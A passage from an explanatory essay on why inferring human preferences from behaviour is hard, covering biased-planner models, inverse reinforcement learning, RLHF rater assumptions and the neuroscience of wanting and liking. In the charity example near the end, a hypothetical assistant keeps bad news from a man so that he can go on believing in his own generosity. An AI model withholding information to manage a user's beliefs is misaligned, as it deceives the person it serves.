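Simplicity is much less useful for adding the labels. Suppose the observer requires only that beliefs and preferences both respond to observations and both feed into a part that selects actions. The observer can then swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or move the boundaries between the parts. If "action selector" covers almost the whole algorithm, and beliefs and preferences only pass information along, the result is nearly the indifferent pair. If "preferences" covers almost everything, the result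 is the greedy pair or its negative. A simplicity prior tends to favour these labellings because they don't need detailed boundaries.

An observer who could see the runner's algorithm could still reach different conclusions about what she wants, depending on how its parts were labelled. One part might give running a 1 and television a 0, while another detects tiredness and sends her to the sofa. If the observer labels the numbers as preferences and the response to tiredness as a weakness, the conclusion is that she wants to run. But if the observer labels the numbers as her beliefs about what her friends admire and the response to tiredness as her preference, the conclusion is that she wants to rest.

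One commenter on the post was more hopeful, because dividing a program into reusable parts usually makes it shorter. For example, hockey teams change ends for the second period. A description of the match that separates what each team wants from how it plays can account for the change by swapping the teams' goals. Armstrong answered that people find this division easy because they already have a theory of other minds, and that an agent without one might divide things differently. He accepted that it may instead divide them the same way, and thought the question was worth testing.

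Armstrong suggests defining "preference" so richly that only something that is clearly a preference fits the definition. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. If one conversation with her friends changed the runner's numbers overnight, that would be a reason to label them beliefs. We could also assume that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that a sudden change in someone's preferences usually comes with a personal crisis. Each assumption excludes some labellings, and enough of them might leave only a few. But a person has to supply these assumptions, because observation alone gives at most white-box knowledge.

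In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong and a critic discussed whether neuroscientists could do this for a human brain. Armstrong proposed looking for the moments when a person imagines a situation and marks one outcome as better than another. The critic replied that when Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain also contains marks that belong to her model of Bob, so the observer needs a rule for telling which ones are hers. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data were not good enough for this and would still not be in ten years. Armstrong conceded that this use of neuroscience was, for now, mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The critic still thought it was the most promising approach to learning values.

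### Combining choices, approval and statements

An AI could combine several kinds of evidence. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), the companion to the post about black and white boxes, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for doing so.

In the optimistic scenario, people label a small number of examples. They might label a particular case of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, as a bias, and specify that people are at least weakly rational. From these examples, which contain little information themselves, a program forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then identify which passages are lies, metaphors or exaggerations, so it can use everything that people have written about one another, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels.

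In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for the program to separate them using a few labelled examples. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. It may have more in common with liking chocolate than with hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming. Brains also reuse their parts, and moral feelings about purity draw on some of the same machinery as disgust. The program would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere. Correcting those mistakes would help only a little, because the program would go wrong again on cases that nobody had labelled.

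Neither greater intelligence nor more reading would solve this problem. Armstrong takes a line from Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Readers interpret this ranking by asking whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. They answer using what they already know about human beliefs and wants. A program without that knowledge could predict that someone would write the sentence without learning anything about what people prefer. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* imagines a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds, all of Wikipedia and perfect predictions of human behaviour. It could still conclude that people are fully rational and, according to the post, "would not be wrong."

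Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's scenarios, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose the runner watches television every weekday evening, but says yes whenever a program offers to book her a running partner. If she has the same wants and beliefs when she acts and when she approves, the difference must come from bias. Martin expects approval to be less biased than action, or at least biased differently. For example, people seem to discount the future more when they act than when they say what they want.

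The comparison could show that a bias exists, but it can't show on its own where the bias is. Tiredness may distort the runner's choices, or a wish to seem disciplined may distort her approval. Any bias that affects both equally would remain hidden. Martin accepted that people would still have to label some biases for the program, but hoped it would need fewer labels than with a single source. Researchers could start to find out how many fewer by measuring how often programs trained on choices and programs trained on approval recommend different things.

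### Evolution and shared psychology

The reader who thought Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem accepted their conclusion for a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. But people are not random minds, since they evolved and they resemble the people trying to understand them.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss using evolution as evidence. Many biases might turn out to be good uses of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. If so, a theory of those environments would indicate which planners are likely. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". People who use contraception, for example, are not trying to have as many descendants as possible.

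A more basic difficulty is that natural selection depends on what animals do, and all compatible pairs describe the same behaviour. An animal would leave the same number of descendants whichever pair described it, so selection can't favour the intended pair over its negative. Evolution can explain why a tired woman feels drawn to the sofa, since saving energy helped her ancestors survive, but an observer can't infer from this whether the feeling reflects what she wants or gets in the way of it.

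Shared psychology narrows the options much more. If someone walks past the nearest coffee shop to reach another a few streets away, most people will infer that she prefers the coffee there. People also tend to agree on when someone is angry, and they tend to agree that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. *Figuring out what Alice wants* therefore describes learning what people value as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An AI could adopt the assumptions people already make about each other without having to derive them from first principles.

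These assumptions might not transfer to other kinds of mind. The same reader thought even an alien could provide useful evidence, through its species' history and what it seemed to say about its values. But observers would need some idea of what the alien believed and wanted before they could translate its signals as statements about values. With a human stranger, they can start by assuming she is like them.

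A critic in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the assumptions in people's heads are just as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier to extract, but did not think either problem was insoluble. He also saw an advantage in starting with the assumptions, because an AI that had learned them could apply them to anyone, whereas learning one person's values would not tell it anyone else's. The critic also worried that people misjudge each other. The runner's friends might all agree that she wants to run, and an AI that had learned to judge her as they do would book the partner even if they were wrong.

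## What can be learned once something is assumed about how people plan

People judge one another using assumptions that nobody has fully written down. Researchers who want a program to do the same have to write down some of those assumptions. The most direct way is to list the mistakes a person might be making, describe each one mathematically, and have the program infer which ones she is making and what she wants.

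### A menu of biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a program to account for two kinds of mistake, acting on false beliefs and abandoning plans. They modelled abandoned plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means the person favours the present more strongly.

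Suppose that k is 1 for the runner. An evening of television is worth 3 to her, and she enjoys it at once. A run is worth 5, but she feels the benefit only the next day. Her comparison changes as the evening approaches:

| When she compares them | Television | Run |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | 3/2 = 1.5 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| That evening | 3/1 = 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 |

A woman would rather run tomorrow evening than watch television, but when the evening comes, she would rather watch television. Someone who discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, never changes her mind in this way.

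What she does also depends on whether she expects to change her mind. A *Naive* planner assumes that she will still prefer the run when the evening comes, so she sets an alarm and then switches it off. A *Sophisticated* planner predicts that she will give in, and might arrange to meet a friend at the park straight after work. In Evans and colleagues' model, both choose by the Boltzmann formula, applied to the expected utility

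EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)],

where U is the reward for an action, s′ is the next state and a′ is what the person predicts she will do there. The Naive planner predicts a′ as if she would still see that choice from a distance of d + 1 steps. The Sophisticated planner predicts it with the delay reset to 0, which is how she will really choose.

The program starts with uniform probabilities over a range of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, then updates them all together from what the person does. Evans and colleagues tested it on people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but goes into a doughnut shop that she passes on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. The program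 infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped for the doughnut when she passed the shop.

Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a Sophisticated planner would. But if a nearby noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she might have been heading there first. The program keeps both explanations, and assigns the noodle shop a high reward only in cases where she believed it was open.

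In a third example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. A program that assumes people are time-consistent infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of only 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, but this rises if the program initially assigns a lower probability to very noisy choices. The conclusion therefore depends on how probable each kind of error is assumed to be before any choices are observed.

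Evans and colleagues compared the program with people's own judgements. They showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks in which the same person had gone straight to the cafe, and asked them to rate several explanations from 1 to 3. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. Human judgement is the right standard here because the intended pair is defined as the one people would judge reasonable. But the earlier walks had shown them which restaurant the person liked. Without that background, people gave a range of explanations, and the program could reproduce the range but not identify which explanation was right.

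The candidate planners exclude the degenerate pairs because none of them returns a fixed route regardless of what the person wants, or seeks what the person wants least. Evans and colleagues assume that these candidates include the mistake the person actually makes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

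*More Than Irrational* (2025) extends earlier models of how people plan by adding imperfect memory. A person can then act sensibly on what she remembers and still seem irrational to an observer who remembers everything. Its program infers both how her memory works and what she currently remembers by tracking many guesses and giving more weight to those that predict her next action. It assumes that she and the observer both know how the environment works, and the paper acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents.

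### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer could learn how someone plans from occasions when her wants are not in doubt, instead of listing biases. A chess player usually wants to win, so her losing moves show how she goes wrong. Suppose a sponsor pays the runner so much per run that she certainly wants to run every day, but she still watches television every weekday evening and runs on Saturday.

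This achieves little by itself, as the earlier count of her planners shows. With rewards of −1, 0 or 1 there were 81 reward functions and 4^81 planners. The sponsored week rules out the three quarters of planners that turn "wants to run every day" into some other week. Then the sponsor leaves, her wants may change, and the observer sees her keep the same timetable. That timetable has a likelihood of 1 under the known reward function. Under each of the other 80 its likelihood is still 1/4, because the remaining planners can turn those reward functions into any week. So the observer has no new reason to think that she wants rest rather than that she hates both running and television. Each further known reward function removes three quarters of the remaining planners, but even with 80 known, the likelihood under the last one would still be 1/4.

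Known rewards help only if the observer assumes that she plans in much the same way whatever she wants. Suppose that in each of her two situations she follows one of four rules: take the action with the higher reward, take the one with the lower reward, always watch television, or always run. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 planners, ignoring ties. The sponsored week cuts them to 4:

| | Weekday evening | Saturday |
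|---|---|---|
| After the sponsored week | lower reward, or always television | higher reward, or always run |
| After a week with a bad knee | always television | higher reward |

In the second known week, her knee hurts, so she wants to watch television every day, and does. Only one planner remains. Without the assumption of regularity, the same two weeks would have left 4^79 planners, so the narrowing comes almost entirely from that assumption rather than from the known rewards.

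Even an observer who knows her planner completely cannot learn what she wants on weekday evenings, because she sits down whatever the reward. The observer can infer her wants only for Saturday. An observer can correct for mistakes that only distort the evidence of what a person wants, but a mistake like her weekday one leaves no evidence to correct.

Shah and colleagues tested a general version of the regularity assumption in 2019. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and represented her planner with a neural network that carries out an approximate version of the calculation a rational planner would use. The method has two steps:

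1. Train the network on tasks where both the reward and the behaviour are known, until it turns the rewards into the behaviour.
2. Fix the network, take a new task where only the behaviour is known, and adjust a guessed reward until the network's output matches what the person did.

Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards, which learns the planner and the rewards together. Assuming that people plan consistently is not enough here, because someone who minimises −R plans just as consistently as someone who maximises R. The researchers therefore also assumed that people are close to optimal, and pushed the network towards optimal planning.

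The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss far outweighed the benefit, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already knew about human biases.

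A later method avoids the weak step by not learning a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grid, with 5,000 training examples, it came close to the best possible score for all six types of demonstrator, with and without added noise, and matched or beat the 2019 method in every case. On that benchmark, at least, the engineering problem Shah and colleagues ran into no longer looks like the main obstacle.

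Schwarzer and colleagues also tried simulated robot arms. The program received 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In one experiment the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that assume good demonstrations made no progress. In another experiment the demonstrator circled around the wrong place, and the scores were 93% for reaching and 78% for picking up and placing. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, those scores fell to 50% and 2%.

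Some demonstrators reliably headed for a predictably wrong position, such as the mirror image of the goal. The program handled these errors well because it could learn to reverse them. The labels therefore let it tell a reward from its opposite, which a simplicity prior could not be trusted to do. But if the program were then used on someone with the opposite habit, it would infer the opposite of what she wanted.

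Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, the inferred reward approaches the average of all rewards consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No method can do better with the same behaviour, but this average may still differ from the true reward. Suppose that, among people in the training data with the runner's timetable, 70% wanted to run on weekdays and 30% wanted to rest. The program would calculate that running is better for her by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and book the partner, which would be wrong for three in ten such people.

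The proof assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the people in the training data, and that someone has labelled what those people wanted. For a simulated robot arm, the labels are available because an engineer wrote the reward, but nobody has a comparable record of what people want from their evenings. Researchers could collect data from games and laboratory tasks, where the aim is clear. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a program that had learned how the runner misjudges a chess position might not help explain why she stays on the sofa.

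### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service might watch westerns and comedies for a month before settling on thrillers, and an observer who assumed she already knew what she liked would misjudge her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can infer about a person's preferences if that person's choices improve with practice.

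They first assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero as the number of choices, T, grows. The observer can then simply guess that the best option is whatever she chose last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers, because the observer repeats her choices one step later and adds only the loss from the first guess.

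But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything else. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes all films equally. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these possibilities, so the observer's worst-case total error grows in proportion to T. If the service then lost its thrillers, the observer would not know what to suggest.

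A *Boltzmann* learner reveals more. Her estimates of the rewards improve with experience, but she never entirely stops choosing worse options, and she chooses them less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer count her choices and work backwards. If p(a) is the share of times she has chosen option a, the estimated reward, up to a constant, is

R(a) = (1/β)·(log p(a) − average of log p over all options).

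If she has chosen thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, then with β = 1 the estimated rewards are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. If thrillers disappeared, the observer would suggest a comedy. The observer's average error shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. When her own errors add up no faster than √T, the observer's average error after 10,000 choices is roughly a tenth of what it was after 100. The bound is much weaker if she rarely chooses some option, because the observer then has few choices from which to estimate its reward.

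A person who gets better at choosing what she likes may reveal less about her other preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the Boltzmann model does not capture human limits, because a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to know every reward exactly to make mistakes at the right rate. Both the Boltzmann model and the no-regret model assume that the person ends up favouring what is best for her. Suppose a runner wants to run but has given in and watched television every weekday evening for ten years. She is not a no-regret learner, and an observer who assumed she was would conclude that she wants to watch television.

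### What a wrong assumption costs

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2022) studies what happens in general when an observer assumes the wrong planner. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise its theorems as showing that such an observer almost always infers the wrong reward function. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the observer can still recommend the right behaviour, given enough data, but only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The runner who wants to run on weekdays does not meet this condition at all.

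An observer can identify the best action and still be badly wrong about how much better it is. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 95% of the time, however much better it is. She prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and keeping her job to losing it by 2. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 3 infers a difference of ln(0.95/0.05)/3 ≈ 0.98 in both cases. It would choose correctly for her in either decision alone, but if it had to weigh them against each other, it would let her lose her job so that she could have tea instead of coffee twice.

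Small errors in the assumed planner can also matter a lot. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. A choice between two options illustrates how this can happen. If rewards have no upper limit and β = 1, someone who picks the better option 99.9% of the time values it about 6.9 more than the other. If she picks it 99.9999% of the time, the difference is about 13.8. The difference in reward doubles even though the two rates are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. Hong and colleagues' result concerns the worst case, so a slightly wrong planner may still be useful, but the observer can't conclude from a good fit to behaviour that the inferred reward is nearly right.

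Mistakes can also make a person's wants easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give the example of someone who could try for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her choice which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

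Suppose the chance of falling in is 50%, falling costs 10, and the larger reward is worth 4. A rational person expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 from trying, and stays away. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is only 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, so she tries, and the observer learns which reward she prefers. But an observer who assumed she was rational and knew the real risk would conclude that the reward was worth more than 10 to her, because nothing less would justify a 50% chance of falling.

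Chan and colleagues tested this more widely with simulated people. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes how such studies produce biased planners by changing the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of an action. In the simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy gave significantly worse results than assuming the right bias. An observer who assumed the right bias could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, so biases like the optimist's are useful only to an observer who already knows about them.

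### Learning from people's comparisons

Engineers who train language models usually rely on a Boltzmann-like assumption too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers and say which is better. A program fits a reward to these comparisons, and the engineers then train the language model to earn more of that reward. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

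P(A over B) = exp(α·r_A) / (exp(α·r_A) + exp(α·r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two actions, with α in place of β. If 73% of raters prefer A and α = 1, the program infers that A is better by 1.

The formula allows for random mistakes by raters, but not for mistakes they share. Suppose 73% of raters choose a wrong answer because it sounds more confident. The program gives the wrong answer a reward 1 higher than the right one, and collecting more comparisons from similar raters only reduces the uncertainty in this estimate. A Boltzmann observer misread the runner's television evenings in the same way.

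A more cautious observer could use only the order of a comparison and ignore the percentages. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of evidence as the set of rewards it allows, and keep only the rewards that are in every set. Let x be how much better running is than television for the runner on a weekday evening. If the observer assumes that she loses at most 0.5 by watching television, her behaviour allows any x up to 0.5. If she also says that she would prefer an evening's running, and the observer believes her, x is at least 0, so it must lie between 0 and 0.5. But if she actually loses 1 by staying in, the true value is outside this range, and the observer could not detect the mistake from this evidence. The observer can be sure that at least one assumption is wrong only when no value satisfies all of them.

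Raters' choices may also depend on how well they expect the system to perform, not only on the two pieces of behaviour they are shown. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safer one. Two raters who want the same thing from the car should choose differently if they disagree about how well it will drive. One who expects it to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve now and then should prefer the longer route, even if both videos show a safe arrival.

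Existing formulas leave out how the rater expects the car to drive after each action. One common version scores each video by its total reward, and another scores each action by how good it would be if the car drove perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead score each action by how good it would be if the car then drove as the rater expects. They prove that if her comparisons contain no noise and training satisfies all of them, an error of δ in her estimate of one action's value can make the trained car lose at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 could lead to a loss of up to 5.

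They then simulated raters and a machine that moved around a grid with two cliffs. The machine made a random move some of the time, and the raters assumed a rate of random moves that might be wrong. The table gives the machine's average score after training:

| Rate the raters assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
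| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with the right belief produced the best machine in three of the four columns, though only narrowly when the true rate was 0.3. In the fourth column, where the true rate was 0.1, raters who wrongly assumed a perfect machine did better.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After the researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe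 drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

The experiment was about cars, and the effect may not be the same size for raters of language models. But it is direct evidence that people with no reason to want different things can give different comparisons after watching a single video. A program using the standard formula would infer that they want different things. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the machine can currently do before asking for comparisons. They warn that a misleading sample could steer raters towards the answers the developers prefer.

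Some assistants learn from whether a user accepts their suggestions. This is close to Martin's proposal of comparing what people do with what they approve of, and approval has its own distortions. A programmer might reject an excellent rewrite of her code because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this cost in their model of the user. The probability that she accepts a proposal is

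P(accept) = σ(κ·[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is than what she has now, d is the size of the change, g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check, ρ is how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ plays the same role as β. In one of their illustrations, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, g(d) is d², and a change of size d improves the work by d. She accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time, and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time, although it would improve the work the most.

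An observer who used the plain Boltzmann formula would infer from the 18% that the largest change made her work worse by 1.5, when it really made it better by 3. An assistant that relied on this inference would stop offering her large improvements. Zhu and colleagues' assistant could instead offer the same improvement in smaller steps.

To do so, the assistant needs to know ρ. It learns little about ρ from proposing small changes, which are easy to check whatever ρ is, or enormous ones, which she rejects almost every time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most informative proposal is one that she will probably reject. In the illustration, it is a change of about size 3, which she rejects more than four times in five. An assistant that only tried to have its suggestions accepted would seldom make such a proposal. In simulations, an assistant that planned for what it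 would learn from her answers did better than simpler ones when the difficulty of checking was the main problem.

Zhu and colleagues have to assume how the difficulty of checking a change grows with its size, and they base this on psychological evidence that people resist larger departures from the status quo. They also assume that this resistance comes from the difficulty of evaluating the proposal, not from what the user wants. If she likes her code as it is and dislikes large changes for their own sake, the penalty for large changes belongs in her reward, and the assistant should leave the code alone.

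## Which parts of a mind count as what it wants

Zhu and colleagues' assistant can't learn from a programmer's answers until someone decides whether her resistance to large changes is part of what she wants. Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to face the same decision about much of the mind. This is one reason he doubts that Occam's razor will be enough, and it would apply even if the razor led us to exactly the right account of how a person works.

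Kokotajlo thinks that better theories of the brain will explain behaviour with concepts nobody has yet, and that the simplest account of a person will have many components. He expects people to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should surpass. He would call the first group the reward and the second the planner. As an example of the kind of theory he means, he mentions Karl Friston's work on free energy, in which a brain acts to make its sensations match its expectations. A want is itself a kind of expectation in that theory, so beliefs and desires are not separate components.

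This reverses Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, which assumes that a person has a reward and the machine has to find it. In Kokotajlo's version, people decide what the machine should serve, and that decision determines what counts as part of the reward. Suppose a perfect search for the simplest mechanism produced a complete list of the parts of the runner's mind, with one that registers tiredness, one that imagines how she will feel tomorrow and one that remembers what her friends said. The list could explain what she does every evening, but it would not show whether an assistant should respect her tiredness or help her overcome it. Kokotajlo calls this a debate about what rationality is, because putting tiredness in the planner implies that she would be more rational without its influence. He thinks the debate may depend on subjective considerations and may be intractable.

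The reward may not exist until someone asks for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values can't be compared on a common scale. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives an example of how a question can create a want. A customer orders baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. He had no number in mind, but if he names one and is a man of his word, he then has an interest in getting exactly that many. An assistant that asked the runner how many runs a week she wanted might likewise create the preference it recorded.

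### Five cases

In each of these cases, one component could go on either side of the line:

| Case | If the component belongs to the reward | If it belongs to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Habit: a woman drives her old route to work, although a new road is ten minutes faster | She likes the familiar road. The assistant leaves her route alone. | She has never reconsidered. The assistant directs her to the new road. |
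| Addiction: a man buys cigarettes every evening and has paid for two courses to help him stop | He wants cigarettes. The assistant orders them before he runs out. | He wants to stop, and the craving gets in his way. The assistant books a third course. |
| Fear: a man takes a 14-hour train journey to avoid a two-hour flight | He wants to avoid the dread. The assistant books a sleeping compartment. | He exaggerates the danger. The assistant books the flight and shows him the accident figures. |
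| False belief: a man plays the same lottery numbers every week because he thinks they are due to win | He enjoys a week of hoping. The assistant buys the ticket. | He wants money and misjudges the odds. The assistant explains them and suggests a savings account. |

The false belief seems the easiest to classify, since hardly anyone wants to be wrong. Someone could tell the man the true odds and see whether he still buys a ticket. If we assume that real wants survive the correction of false beliefs, then his stopping would show that he was playing for the money. Telling the driver about the new road would be a similar test. Without that assumption, the test can't distinguish between the two accounts, because every compatible pair predicts the same response to the news.

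The test is less useful for the smoker, who already knows the risks. He acts on his craving every evening and has acted on his wish to stop twice. Counting purchases is a poor way to compare the two desires, since the large gap mostly reflects how much more often people need to buy cigarettes than enrol on a course.

The fear may be partly a preference and partly a bias. Suppose we score how bad each option is for the man, giving 3 to twelve extra hours of travel and 5 to two hours of dread. The train is then the better choice for him even if he knows exactly how safe flying is. The assistant could book the train and also offer him a course for nervous flyers, which might end the dread. Whether he should take the course depends on how much he minds being a person who can't fly, and the assistant can't learn that from his train bookings.

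The fifth case is Kokotajlo's example of a man who gives little to charity, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. Either he cares about the poor and has an excuse for each failing, or he wants his peers and himself to believe that he cares. An assistant that treated him as caring about the poor would move his donations to a more effective charity and set up an anonymous monthly transfer. An assistant that treated him as wanting to seem caring would book him a table at a charity dinner. It would also keep bad news about the charity from him so that he could go on believing in his own generosity.

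If the two motives take equally long to describe and each of three excuses takes 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the cynical account by about a billion to one (2^30). The odds fall to about a thousand to one if a single 10-bit excuse covers all three failings, such as the man being too lazy to give unless somebody asks him to his face. Kokotajlo accepts that one such case could at most be a counterexample to the razor, and he doesn't think this one is. But even if the cynical account is correct, the man might read it, feel ashamed, and say that he would rather care about the poor than seem to. The assistant would then have to decide whether his shame is part of what he wants, and comparing program lengths will not help with that.

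### Wanting, liking and habit

Neuroscientists have found several brain processes that one could reasonably call the reward. Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive them to seek food. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when the researchers put sugar solution on the rats' tongues, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice did, but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

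Berridge and Robinson concluded that "wanting", the pull a thing exerts, is separate from "liking", the pleasure of having it. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the pull stronger while the pleasure stays the same or fades. If this is right, the smoker's purchases show how strongly cigarettes attract him but are weak evidence of how much he enjoys them. Both wanting and liking differ from his considered judgement that he would be better off without cigarettes.

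Habit can also lead an animal to work for something it no longer wants. In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with an injection that caused nausea. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain can choose an action either by predicting its consequences or by relying on stored values, which it learns from past rewards and updates slowly. Researchers have had trouble producing Adams's effect in people just by giving them more training, so it is unclear how much of human behaviour is habitual in this strict sense.

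For the runner's weekday evenings, these processes could point in different directions:

| Candidate for the reward | What would indicate it | What it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | how hard she works to reach each option | television |
| Enjoyment | how she feels while doing each one | running |
| Stored value | what she does before she has thought about it | television |
| Considered goal | what she chooses after comparing the consequences | running |

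Adding the candidates together would require a common scale, and nobody has a rule for how many units of pull are worth one unit of enjoyment. Suppose the pull favours television by 2, while her enjoyment and her considered goal each favour running by 1. With equal weights, the total favours neither. If we measured the pull in units half the size, its number would double and the total would favour television.

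The brain evidence is more useful against the negated pairs. If the runner enjoys her runs, plans them and feels drawn to races, it is hard to find any process in her that treats running as something to avoid. But researchers had to decide which signs meant pleasure and which meant displeasure. They took lip-licking as a sign of pleasure partly because hungry animals and human babies do it when they taste sugar, and make a different face when they taste something bitter. That interpretation assumes that sugar is pleasant to a hungry animal, which is a very safe assumption but not one that came from the dopamine measurements.

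### Two translations of one language

Several philosophers have asked whether there is a fact about what a person means or wants beyond what observers can find out. W. V. O. Quine asked this about meaning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and she writes down "rabbit". She checks her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker agrees. Another translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". Since a part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, every answer that supports one translation also supports the other.

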